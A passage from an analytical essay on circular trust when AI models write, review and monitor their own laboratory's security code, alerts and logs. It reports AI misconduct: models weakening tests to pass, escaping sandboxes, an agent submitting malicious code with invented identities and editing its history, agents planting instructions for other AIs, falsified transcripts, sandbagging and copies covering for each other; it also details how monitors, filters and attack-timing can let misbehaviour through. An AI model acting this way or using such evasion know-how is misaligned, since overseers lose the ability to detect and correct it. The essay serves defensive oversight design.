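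How much circular trust remains depends on who writes the invariants, which Anthropic's short description of its tests leaves open. If one model writes both the network rule and the invariant, a single misunderstanding can produce a faulty rule and a test that accepts it. Who can change the invariants later matters just as much. If the model can edit the test in the same pull request as the rule, it can respond to a failed test by weakening it to make the backup work, perhaps with a plausible comment that the old version was out of date. Models have learned similar shortcuts in training, such as writing code that produces the answers a test expects without solving the problem.

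A laboratory could let models propose new invariants freely, because an unnecessary prohibition usually only wastes time. A person should have to approve removing or loosening an invariant, and that approval should be recorded in a file that the model has no permission to change. The program that runs the test and the machine that reports its result must be protected in the same way. Otherwise, agents with the kind of access that agents gained at OpenAI could make a failed test look like a pass.

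Laboratories also need to repeat the tests after a change goes live, since later changes can undo an invariant even if their descriptions don't refer to it. OpenAI recommends that companies continuously have their own AI agents try to break the most important invariants. As when a model tests its own sandbox, the agents could hold back. A written invariant improves this practice because, when an agent claims to have broken the rule, an ordinary program can check whether the forbidden message arrived. The laboratory then needs to trust the agents only when they report nothing.

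### How much of the infrastructure has to be new

These methods are easier to apply to a system that changes slowly. Buck Shlegeris, who studies how to control AI systems that may be plotting against their developers, asks whether AI companies will have that advantage. In Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?*, he imagines a company with 200,000 copies of a superhuman coding model, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The numbers come from a forecast called AI 2027.

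In the better outcome, the models use the infrastructure without developing it. They submit jobs to a scheduler, the program that decides what runs on which machine, and the scheduler keeps each job within its permissions. In the worse outcome, the models rewrite the scheduler, the routers, the core of the operating system and the software that connects the chips. People would then have to look for faults in a large amount of new code written by the models it is meant to contain. Shlegeris considers even the better outcome dangerous, because a model that only submits jobs could still poison the data for its successors.

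He gives several reasons to expect pressure towards new infrastructure. New hardware needs new code, and some networking equipment already lets customers program it. Faster code saves money, though he guesses that most of the savings come from code that doesn't affect security. A company might also rewrite its software because it fears that attackers know of flaws in the standard products.

Shlegeris argues that a shortage of computing power could lead AI companies to stop keeping workers apart. Companies now give researchers separate environments, which wastes some computing power but stops them from disrupting each other's work. In the company he imagines, the number of coders grows far faster than the supply of computing power, leaving each coder with about a thousandth as much as before, by his rough estimate. The company would then be tempted to put many agents on one shared machine.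 This would weaken security even if nobody wrote faulty code, because the separate environments had helped enforce it. On the other hand, cheap AI labour would make it practical to use detailed permissions that human staff would find too tedious. Shlegeris is unsure how these pressures will balance.

The events of 2026 give some support to his point about rewriting for security. After its models escaped, OpenAI began introducing a new security architecture for its research clusters. Anthropic had started a similar effort in April, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and it later moved its riskiest sandboxes to stronger isolation. Both companies had good reasons to act quickly, but when models write most of a company's code, as Clinton says they do at Anthropic, an urgent security project may also produce more containment software written by models.

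One reason to keep old parts is that many users have had years to find faults in them. Old parts also help avoid circular trust. If people finished a scheduler or a firewall before a model existed, that model cannot have put a fault in it, by accident or on purpose, so the laboratory can rely on that part without first deciding whether to trust the model.

Old parts can still fail. OpenAI's package service was an existing product from an outside company, and agents found several previously unknown flaws in it. The operating system flaw they used on 19 July was already public, so the machine needed a newer version. At Anthropic, the instructions that switched off the permission checks were dangerous because nobody had revisited them. Years of ordinary use are also weak evidence of how a product will hold up against thousands of persistent agents, and every repair adds new code, which a model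 may have written. A laboratory can limit these risks by using few, small programs to schedule jobs, run firewalls and separate sandboxes, and by having people write the repairs to them.

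## Reviewing code written by the same model

Settings, tests and repairs usually reach live machines as pull requests. At Anthropic, Claude now writes most of the code in these pull requests, and a Claude model also reviews nearly every change before anyone merges it. The protection this gives depends on how often the author and reviewer miss the same flaw, and on how carefully a person then reads the changes.

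### Who writes and who reviews

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before its coding agent, Claude Code, launched in February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines. Its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also include scripts and experimental code.

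The figures for other companies are harder to interpret. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also given a figure of 80%. As The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* points out, this could mean that AI writes 80% of the lines or only that it helps write them. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, accounts for 99.8% of the output tokens (small pieces of text) that models generate within the company each week. That figure covers everything the models write for OpenAI's staff, and much of it may never become merged code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The share has presumably risen a good deal since.

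Anthropic has published the most about its reviewers. The first two rows of this table come from the company's own reports, and the third comes from thezvi's commentary on the August report.

| Report | Most capable model in internal use | Model that reviews pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
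| August 2026 | "Model 2", for internal use only | Claude Opus 4.8 |

The reviewer looks for common errors, obvious security vulnerabilities, and mismatches between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. Anthropic says this review matters mainly for infrastructure code, because researchers merge their own code into the main codebase less consistently.

In each report, the reviewer is a less capable model from the same company as the strongest model that might have written the code. One advantage is that the reviewer, being older, will not have a fault that first arose in the newer model's training. But the two models probably share much of their training data, and a stronger author can make mistakes too subtle for a weaker reviewer to notice.

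It is less clear whether a person must still approve each change. The February and April reports state that people review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases, which hold some research code and the large majority of the nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) said that the company's review tool could not approve pull requests and that approval was "still a human call". But thezvi infers from the August report that people no longer do most reviews. This inference fits Clinton's account, in which only the most critical code needs a person's approval.

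If Clinton's rule is the current one, somebody has to decide which changes are critical. A firewall rule that opens a path to the weights is obviously critical, but a small change to a shared library that the firewall uses is easier to misclassify. If a model classifies the changes and mistakenly marks a critical one as non-critical, no person sees it.

Outside the laboratories, many people already merge a model's code without a second person's review. Amplifying (2026) sampled merged pull requests by Codex on the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone other than the author had reviewed 19.2% of them, or 28.6% in projects that belonged to a company or had at least ten stars from users. The median time from opening to merging was eight minutes. Many of these projects are probably small, and the person who opened the pull request may have read it carefully, so the figures are weak evidence about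 practice at Anthropic or OpenAI. They do suggest that review by a second person is rare when no rule requires it.

### How a related reviewer goes wrong

The simplest problem is a shared blind spot. If training never taught a model that a setting is dangerous, the model may choose that setting when it writes code and miss the problem when it reviews the code. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on this. Models were given programming problems with automatic tests, and when a program failed, the model had to explain the fault and then repair it. About a third of GPT-4's repairs passed when it worked from its own explanations, compared with just over half when it worked from explanations written by human programmers. With human explanations, GPT-4 could therefore fix many faults that it had failed to diagnose.

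Models have become far better at finding bugs since then, so that measurement of the gap is out of date. The mechanism may still matter, because a model reviewing its own code is looking for mistakes it already missed once, while writing it.

A reviewer may also prefer text like its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by other models and by people. Without special training, GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own work better, the models' preference for it grew roughly in step, which suggests that recognition contributes to the preference. The quality of a summary is often a matter of taste. Whether a network rule exposes the weights is a question of fact, so taste should matter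 less, but a familiar style could still make a reviewer less suspicious.

In a test closer to code review, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues had models judge whether actions in coding and tool-use tasks were correct and safe (*Self-Attribution Bias*, 2026). The models were more lenient when the action appeared as their own earlier turn in the same conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had written the action did not have this effect. A laboratory can therefore avoid this bias by starting the review in a fresh conversation, as a separate pull-request reviewer normally would. A fresh conversation does not remove blind spots that the writing and reviewing models share through their weights.

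Anthropic checked one of its Claude judges for bias towards models. The company took 129 moments at which a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction and asked various models what they would do next. The judge, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. As a control, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This rules out a judge that always prefers models' suggestions, but a judge with a mild bias towards them could have produced both results.

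Finally, a reviewer may accept the author's explanation. Comparing a change's stated purpose with its effect is a good way to catch undisclosed effects, but it is less useful when the purpose itself is the mistake. In the opening case, the author described the rule as letting one more machine reach the computers that hold the weights, and it did, so a reviewer would have found no mismatch. To catch the error, the reviewer would have had to ask whether a backup job needs that access, and the author's description would already have supplied a plausible answer. A laboratory could make the reviewer rely less on the description by having it work out what the change does before reading it.

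### How often both reviewers miss the same flaw

Suppose that one reviewer misses a share p of all flawed changes and another misses a share q. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss a share pq. The correlation φ measures how far the true joint rate P departs from this. It equals P − pq divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no event with probability p is √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives:

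P = pq + φ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

If both reviewers miss 10% of flaws, they jointly miss 1% when φ is 0 and 5.5% when φ is 0.5. Out of 1,000 flawed changes, that means 55 would get through instead of 10. If φ is 1, the second reviewer would miss the same 100 as the first.

Two reviewers' misses can be highly correlated even if neither reviewer influences the other. If neither model learned to recognise 100 of 1,000 flaws, and both catch the rest, each has a 90% catch rate, but the second catches nothing the first missed. Testing each model separately would not reveal this, so a laboratory has to give both the same flawed changes and count how many both miss.

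One published result comes close to such a count, although for a person and a model. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on past changes to its code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website claude.ai. These bugs had already got past the company's engineers, so the model would have missed about two-thirds of what people missed. As an illustration, suppose that people miss 10% of all flaws and the model misses 40%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 4%. With the two-thirds figure, both miss 6.7%, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.18. (Only the two-thirds comes from Anthropic, and bugs that cause incidents may be harder to spot than most.)

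Catching a third of such bugs is a real gain. But Anthropic credits its engineers with writing that code, so the result measures how well Claude finds people's mistakes rather than its own. Claude's ability to find its own mistakes matters more now that it writes most of the code. I expect the correlation to be higher when the author is a model from the same family.

Some of Anthropic's evidence about the quality of Claude's code also depends on Claude. The company reports that by May 2026 Claude Code succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, with a Claude judge deciding which sessions succeeded. The judge counted a session as a success only if the user had not needed to correct the work, so the score also depended on users' behaviour. A session with a flaw that neither the user nor the judge noticed would still have counted as a success.

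### The person who approves

A person's blind spots should differ from a model's, which is the main reason to keep a person in the process, but this only helps if they read the change. In February, Anthropic reported that most of its staff who supervised Claude Code let it edit code and run simple commands without asking them. When it did ask, their checks seemed weak "against even simple attempts" to make a command look relevant to the task. Anthropic thinks people stop being careful because these checks almost never find anything malicious.

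These remarks concern an engineer's own session, before any pull request exists, and Anthropic adds that staff often skim or read the code anyway. Still, the engineer who submits a change may not have read it closely, so the pull request may be the first time a person examines it. The remarks don't show that review at that later stage is equally weak.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later reported an experiment on how well people check commands. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and the experimenters replaced one ordinary permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether a command needs the user's permission, would have stopped 89% of such commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an employee would,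 but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

Willison (2026), in a commentary also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant permission requests wear people down. He points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader security claims. Adding a tired human reviewer helps little here. If people miss 86.4% of dangerous commands, auto mode misses 11%, and the misses are independent, the formula gives a combined miss rate of about 9.5%. Any positive correlation would bring that rate closer to 11%.

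Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 40% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed about 3% of them, although both groups had the same instruments. A reviewer who sees that Claude found no problems is in much the same position as a student whose aid is silent.

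In April, Anthropic gave a more reassuring account. It said its staff do not blindly trust Mythos Preview, because they know its common mistakes, such as writing vulnerable code or overstating research results, which gives them good reason to check its work. This is plausible, but the safeguard depends on the model making mistakes often enough to keep people alert. The rate at which staff correct Claude or take over from it has been falling for a year. Anthropic attributes this to better code, which is probably the main cause, but the rate would also fall if people checked less.

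Human reviewers have more code to check. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and the company says that human review has become a bottleneck. An engineer who spent the same amount of time on review as in 2024 would have about an eighth as much time for each line.

### A malicious change to a real project

A July 2026 test showed what a careful human reviewer can prevent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

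In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that the attempts caused real-world harm.

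AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. But agents sometimes acted this way even when they had everything they needed, so the mistake doesn't fully explain what happened. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real.

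The maintainer had no connection to the agent's task and no reason to want the change merged. Inside a laboratory, the reviewer often works with the person who requested the change, and both may want the slow backup job fixed by the evening. AISI describes the margin as narrow in several cases because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A model reviewer would not necessarily have been safer, because agents in the same test also planted instructions where they expected other AI systems to find and follow them. A model that reviews code has to read whatever the author put there, including text meant to influence the review.

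### What removing the model would cost

A laboratory could avoid circular trust in code review by using only human reviewers, but it would then miss flaws that models find. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its current review tool. Anthropic describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have broken authentication, the check on who is connecting. The tool flagged the change as critical, and the engineer said they would not have caught the problem alone. In a project by another company, TrueNAS, the tool found an older bug in code next to the proposed change. The bug was silently wiping stored encryption keys.

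The tool sends out several agents that look for bugs in parallel, try to confirm what they find, and rank it by severity. It reports something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. That figure may overstate the tool's accuracy, since a busy engineer can ignore a wrong finding without marking it, and it doesn't measure the flaws the tool misses. Still, an engineer can check each reported bug directly, as with a reported sandbox flaw. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25, so running one on almost every change is practical.

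The formula also favours keeping the model, as long as people remain careful. A person who misses 10% of flaws lets 100 out of 1,000 through. Adding a model that also misses 10% reduces this to 55 even if φ is 0.5. But suppose the model misses 30%, and the person comes to rely on it and starts missing 30% too. With the same correlation, 195 flaws now get through, almost twice as many as the careful person would have missed alone. (These miss rates are invented.)

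It therefore matters whether the model can approve a change or only object to it. If it can only object, as with the tool Anthropic described in March, a compromised reviewer can at worst stay silent or waste people's time, and a person still checks the change. This safeguard works only if the model's silence doesn't make the person read less carefully. For changes to network rules, permissions or sandboxes, a laboratory could have the person record a decision before seeing the model's comments. It could also occasionally insert known flaws to give reviewers something to find and measure how many they miss.

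## Sorting alerts about the model's own behaviour

Agents do many things that never pass through a pull request, such as running commands, starting jobs and deleting files. Laboratories record this activity and search the records for signs of trouble, usually afterwards. People can't read all the records, which are far too numerous, so models read them first and largely decide which ones a person sees.

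### Two kinds of alert

The alert in the opening case, about a machine that downloaded several large files, is an ordinary security alert from a program that watches machines and network traffic. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that systems from its security team and outside vendors watch its servers and staff devices in this way. These systems mainly look for outside attackers and malicious employees, but they may also catch a misaligned model. At the time of the report, they had detected nothing that could conceivably be a model pursuing a seriously misaligned goal.

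Laboratories also monitor their own agents. A monitor is a program, often itself a model, that reads records of a model's activity and flags what looks dangerous. The records are mostly transcripts, which contain the user's request, the agent's written reasoning, its commands and the results. Most of this monitoring is offline, meaning the monitor reads a transcript after the agent has acted.

When a model investigates a stolen password, its conduct is not normally in question. Trust becomes circular if a model may have caused the alert, as in the opening case, or if an attacker has altered the model investigating the alert. In agent monitoring, trust is circular from the start because the laboratory relies on one of its models to judge whether another has behaved well.

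Clinton's account, in which Claude investigates alerts first, is one of the few public descriptions of a laboratory using its own model on ordinary security alerts. More is public about agent monitoring, but as of early 2026 only Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have described theirs, so Google's is hard to compare.

### From 10,000 flags to 20 transcripts

In February, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 as its monitor. For more than 90% of employees, it examined at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced. It also read the agent's earlier actions in the same task each time, so it covered more than 10% of all actions. It raised about 10,000 flags a week.

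Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model, then filtered out common kinds of false alarm. A tool that also ran on Sonnet 4.5 summarised the remaining transcripts. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week, or one for every 500 flags.

Anthropic tested the monitor's recall, which is the share of bad cases it catches. Opus 4.5 caught 91% of 187 subtle simulated attacks, 98% of another 46, and all 37 in a set from AISI. It also caught all five real transcripts that people had edited to include something harmful. But Anthropic had not tested the filter, which could have discarded attacks that the monitor caught.

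By April the monitors ran on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had run a small test of the later stages. Researchers mixed five transcripts from an internal attack exercise into a day of real traffic. The pipeline's second stage, made up of the filter and summaries, brought four of the five to a researcher's attention, even though the filter removes 95% of the flags it receives. That is encouraging, but with only five transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 28% to 99%.

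The pipeline also found several of the most dangerous actions Mythos Preview had taken inside the company, and several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. A laboratory that dropped model monitors to avoid circular trust would lose findings like these.

In August, according to rud.is, Anthropic was using both Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.8 as monitors. Roughly half the text from its agent tools reached the monitor that reads an agent's instructions as well as its output. People read about 50 transcripts a week, the same as in April. If staff were using agents more by then, as seems likely, people were reading a smaller share of the transcripts.

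Later that month, Anthropic extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents that run on its frontier models. It also added a real-time classifier to its evaluations. If an agent tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Before the summer's incidents, the company had mostly run automated reviews of a sample of transcripts after evaluations. Offline monitoring can help people undo a bad code change, but it can't recover weights that have already been copied outside the company.

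OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automatic layers that run before humans respond. The first layer uses activation probes, small classifiers that detect patterns in the numbers a model computes as it works. The other three are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, in that order. The probes are the most distinctive part because they don't rely on what the agent writes about itself. They still need good training examples, and somebody has to decide which of those count as misbehaviour.

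OpenAI also monitors whole tasks, since a series of steps can cause damage even if each looks harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* explains that a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added this monitoring before restoring limited access.

OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that this system was not running at the time. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it already knowing the details of the incident.

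METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has taken part in outside tests that found gaps in monitoring at Anthropic (METR, 2026) and OpenAI (Rein and Kaufman, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026).

### How much reaches a person

A monitor with high recall can still leave a human reviewer with little chance of finding a bad action. Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions in a week, 10 of them bad. The monitor catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. (These numbers are invented, although Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of internal traffic in April.) A filter then keeps 500 of the flags, and the reviewer has time to read 50 of those, chosen at random.

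| Stage | Number of actions | Bad actions among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the agents do | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Flagged by the monitor | About 10,000 | 9 |
| Kept by the filter | 500 | 7 |
| Read by a person | 50 | 0.7 on average |

The person finds an average of 0.7 bad actions a week (50 × 7 ÷ 500), and has about a 52% chance of finding at least one in a given week. The monitor's recall is 90%, but the whole process's recall is only 7%.

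Removing false alarms would help more than catching the last bad action, because false alarms take up most of the person's time. If the monitor caught all 10 bad actions and the filter kept the same proportion of them, the person would find an average of 0.78 a week instead of 0.7. If the filter instead halved its output to 250 flags without losing any of the seven bad ones, the person would find 1.4 a week.

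A laboratory could also hire more readers. At three minutes per flag, 10,000 flags a week would take 500 hours, or about a dozen full-time staff, which a large AI company could easily afford. But some transcripts record hours of work by an agent, and if each flag took half an hour, the laboratory would need about 125 people. Hiring more readers could reduce its reliance on the filter, but probably not eliminate it.

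Ranking the flags takes much less work. If a model sorts the 500 flags by how serious they look, and six of the seven bad ones are among the top 50, a person who reads those 50 finds six, compared with an average of 0.7 in a random 50. But the result depends on the ranking model. If it shares a blind spot with the agent and ranks all seven below the top 50, the person finds none, which is worse than choosing at random. The person also can't detect this failure from the flags they read, because a week with no finds could mean either that the agents behaved well or that the ranking failed.

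Repeated misbehaviour is easier to catch. If the invented numbers stay the same for four weeks, a person reading at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad action. Anthropic makes a related argument about deliberate attacks. If a model decides independently at each of many opportunities whether to attack, the chance that it attacks exactly once is never more than about 37%. The model will therefore probably attack either never or at least twice, and a second attack gives the monitors another chance to catch it.

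This is weaker than it sounds, because much of the remaining 63% is the chance that the model never attacks. A model that attacks once on average has a 37% chance of never attacking, a 37% chance of attacking once, and a 26% chance of attacking more than once. If it attacks at all, it is therefore more likely to attack once than several times. Anthropic's argument works better for a model that misbehaves often. It also doesn't cover an attack that succeeds at once and has irreversible effects, and Anthropic itself makes an exception for attacks that change the model's weights.

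### Two published misses

Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake, in incidents separate from the unmonitored agent's deletion described earlier. Anthropic found that its monitor had flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline. The company thinks this was probably because the second stage emphasised the most dangerous kinds of misconduct, and says it would have liked the pipeline to surface the deletions.

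The filter may well have worked as Anthropic designed it to, but it could remove harm that didn't fit the company's list of the worst dangers before a person saw it. A simple rule could have helped with damage this visible. An ordinary program can count deleted jobs and alert a person when an agent deletes an unusual number, without judging why.

The other miss occurred when Anthropic searched its old records. After OpenAI disclosed its July incident, Anthropic looked for similar cases among about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation. It relied on an agent to search them because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. In August, while assembling records for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Claude had internet access in these too, and they included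 the fourth incident.

Better judgement about each transcript might not have prevented this mistake, because a search can't find problems in transcripts it doesn't cover. A person could check the coverage without reading the transcripts by comparing the scheduling system's list of all evaluation runs with the list of runs searched. Any run that appears only on the schedule needs an explanation.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model practises tasks for rewards), and logs from agents that other agents had started. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

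This is stronger evidence than the original search, partly because the initial scan looked for something concrete. Finding a network address takes only an ordinary text search, with no judgement about whether a model behaved well. The search also found the four known incidents again, so it worked on at least some real cases, although its designers already knew what those looked like. The claim that there were no others still rests on Claude's reading of 9.2 million transcripts. At one minute each, one person would need about 77 working years to read them all, but a team could read a few thousand chosen at random.

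Anthropic also tested whether its newer safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A set of new offline monitors would have caught two of the incidents and missed the one involving Mythos 5. One monitor can therefore sometimes catch what another misses, even when the same company built both.

### Random samples and planted cases

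A laboratory can have people read some transcripts that no model has selected. Anthropic did this when it checked the Claude models that score its training and tests. It reports that the reviewers saw few important misses and no warning signs of deliberate tampering with scores. Random sampling is a good way to find frequent faults, because a model's blind spots don't affect which transcripts people read.

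Reading a random sample of all actions is a poor way to find rare bad ones. In the invented example, a person who read 50 random actions a week out of 1,000,000 would find a bad one about once every 38 years. Reading a random sample of the discarded flags is more productive, but it can still miss bad ones. As a rule of thumb, a person who reads n random items and finds nothing bad can be 95% confident that no more than about 3/n of the whole set is bad. After 300 clean readings that limit is 1%, so 95 of the 9,500 flags that the filter discards each week could still be bad.

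Random reading is most useful alongside a ranking. Suppose that each week the person reads the 40 top-ranked flags and 10 others chosen at random from the remaining 460. If the ranking fails completely and leaves all seven bad flags among the 460, the person will still find about eight bad actions a year through the random readings. Finding even one serious bad action outside the top 40 would be a reason to investigate the ranking. The person gives up only 10 readings a week that could have gone to flags the model ranked higher.

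People who read transcripts also make mistakes. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments, it found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its monitors' correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. A laboratory therefore needs to measure what reviewers do with the alerts they receive, as well as which alerts reach them.

Planted test cases can measure both. Staff put transcripts of known misbehaviour into the normal flow and count how many the monitor flags, how many get through the filter, and how many a person recognises as serious. Someone outside the monitoring team should keep the list of planted cases so that the reviewers don't know which they are. With 100 planted cases instead of five, a result of 80% would put the true rate between about 71% and 87%. The result applies only to the version tested, so the laboratory should repeat the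 test whenever it changes the filter.

The main difficulty is making the planted cases resemble real misbehaviour. Older Claude models at least partly generated some of the simulated attacks in Anthropic's February tests. If a model writes attacks that match what it would classify as an attack, a related monitor may detect them more easily than real misbehaviour, making the measured recall too high. Attacks by outsiders reduce this risk. METR's exercise at Anthropic produced transcripts containing covert attacks, and Anthropic used attack attempts from the exercise in its April tests.

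OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every case employees had independently reported, but this is weak evidence of high recall if employees mostly notice blatant cases.

Planted cases can also help people interpret a fall in flags. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The most likely explanation is that Astra behaves better, and OpenAI's other tests also suggest that it is better aligned. But the count would also halve if both models misbehaved equally often and the monitor caught half as much of Astra's misbehaviour. OpenAI could test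 for this by planting equally serious misbehaviour in each model's style and checking whether the monitor catches the same share of both.

### Older monitors

Anthropic's monitors have often been older than the models they watch. Opus 4.5 monitored Opus 4.6 in February, and Opus 4.6 monitored Mythos Preview in April. As with code review, the older model doesn't have faults that first appeared in the newer one, but it may share others.

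A monitor's lower ability may matter less than a code reviewer's. A reviewer has to detect a subtle flaw in code that is meant to look right, whereas a monitor can often detect the harmful act itself, such as an agent using a password it wasn't given. The agent's written reasoning may also reveal why it acted. This advantage disappears when the harm is subtle, for example when an agent sandbags by doing slightly worse safety research than it could. Anthropic excludes this kind of sandbagging from its claim that its monitors would probably notice serious misconduct.

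If the same model serves as both agent and monitor, one copy might also cover for another. Anthropic tested this by having models act as monitors in situations where a misaligned model might deliberately overlook another copy's bad behaviour, and saw nothing concerning. However, the tests were small, a model wrote the scenarios, and Opus 4.6 did most of the grading. Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

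A monitor that deliberately underperformed, or "sandbagged", would be hard to identify. OpenAI wrote of covert sandbagging in its safety documentation for Astra, quoted by the AI publication Transformer, that "we would likely be unable to catch it." This does not show that Astra sandbags, but if OpenAI used Astra as a monitor, a low number of flags would be weak evidence that the agents it watched were behaving well.

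An older monitor that has already passed many planted tests is therefore a sensible choice, particularly for blatant misconduct. Adding a monitor from another company would be better still, since two Claude models are likely to share more faults than models from different companies. The laboratory would then have to either send sensitive transcripts outside or run the other company's model inside.

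### Logs that the agent cannot alter

All of these checks depend on complete and accurate records. After the July incident at OpenAI, METR found that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications, according to Henry. METR could not rule out that it had missed more convincing ones. Anthropic says its training and evaluation logs allow later investigations "absent tampering", and it found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in Anthropic's own four incidents.

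The usual way to protect a log from tampering is to send each entry immediately to a separate machine that accepts new entries but refuses changes to old ones. Each entry can also include a checksum of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, the checksum in the next entry no longer matches. Recalculating all the later checksums won't hide the change if a person has kept a copy of the latest one elsewhere. An ordinary program can check all this, so people don't have to trust a model to tell them whether the log is intact.

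Even a log that nobody can alter will lack events that were never recorded. When Anthropic's contractor chats ran without their biology filters for eleven months, the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging of their warnings, as rud.is notes. The company had transcripts to search, but no warnings had reached its reviewers. A laboratory should therefore control logging separately from the protection it records, and have a program raise an alarm when expected log entries stop arriving.

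A log can also be an accurate record of a misleading account. Anthropic at first accepted that its models had believed they were in a simulation, because they had written this in their reasoning. It now thinks this was not enough evidence for such strong claims about their beliefs. Records of commands and network traffic are better evidence of what an agent did, as long as a machine outside the agent's control makes them.

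These records also let a laboratory use ordinary security alerts to check its agent monitoring. In the opening case, a network device could record that the extra machine had downloaded several large files, and a program could compare the download with the list of files the backup job was supposed to copy. If they differed, an alert could go straight to a person. A model could still help investigate, but it would not have permission to dismiss the alert.

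## What a model can pass to the next model

If a model wrongly dismisses an alert, a person who spots the mistake can reopen the case. A fault is harder to undo once a model has passed it to its successor, because retiring the old model leaves the fault in the new one. Several writers have compared AI models with Thompson's compiler, whose hidden code survived in the same way each time the compiler was replaced. The comparison explains how a fault can outlast the model it came from, but faults pass from one model to the next less reliably than the comparison implies.

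### The comparison with Thompson's compiler

Itay Yona's *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* starts from Thompson's warning against trusting code you did not create yourself. Training adjusts a model's weights until the model performs well, so they act like a program that no programmer has written or read. Yona argues that anyone able to change the weights could add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a specially chosen input triggers. Making AI friendly to people would not remove this danger, because an attacker could alter a well-behaved model afterwards. Yona concludes that security needs mechanistic interpretability, research into what computations the weights perform.

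Yona covers only half of Thompson's attack. A backdoor in a model's weights is hard to see, like hidden code in an executable, but Yona doesn't explain how the backdoor would get into the next model.

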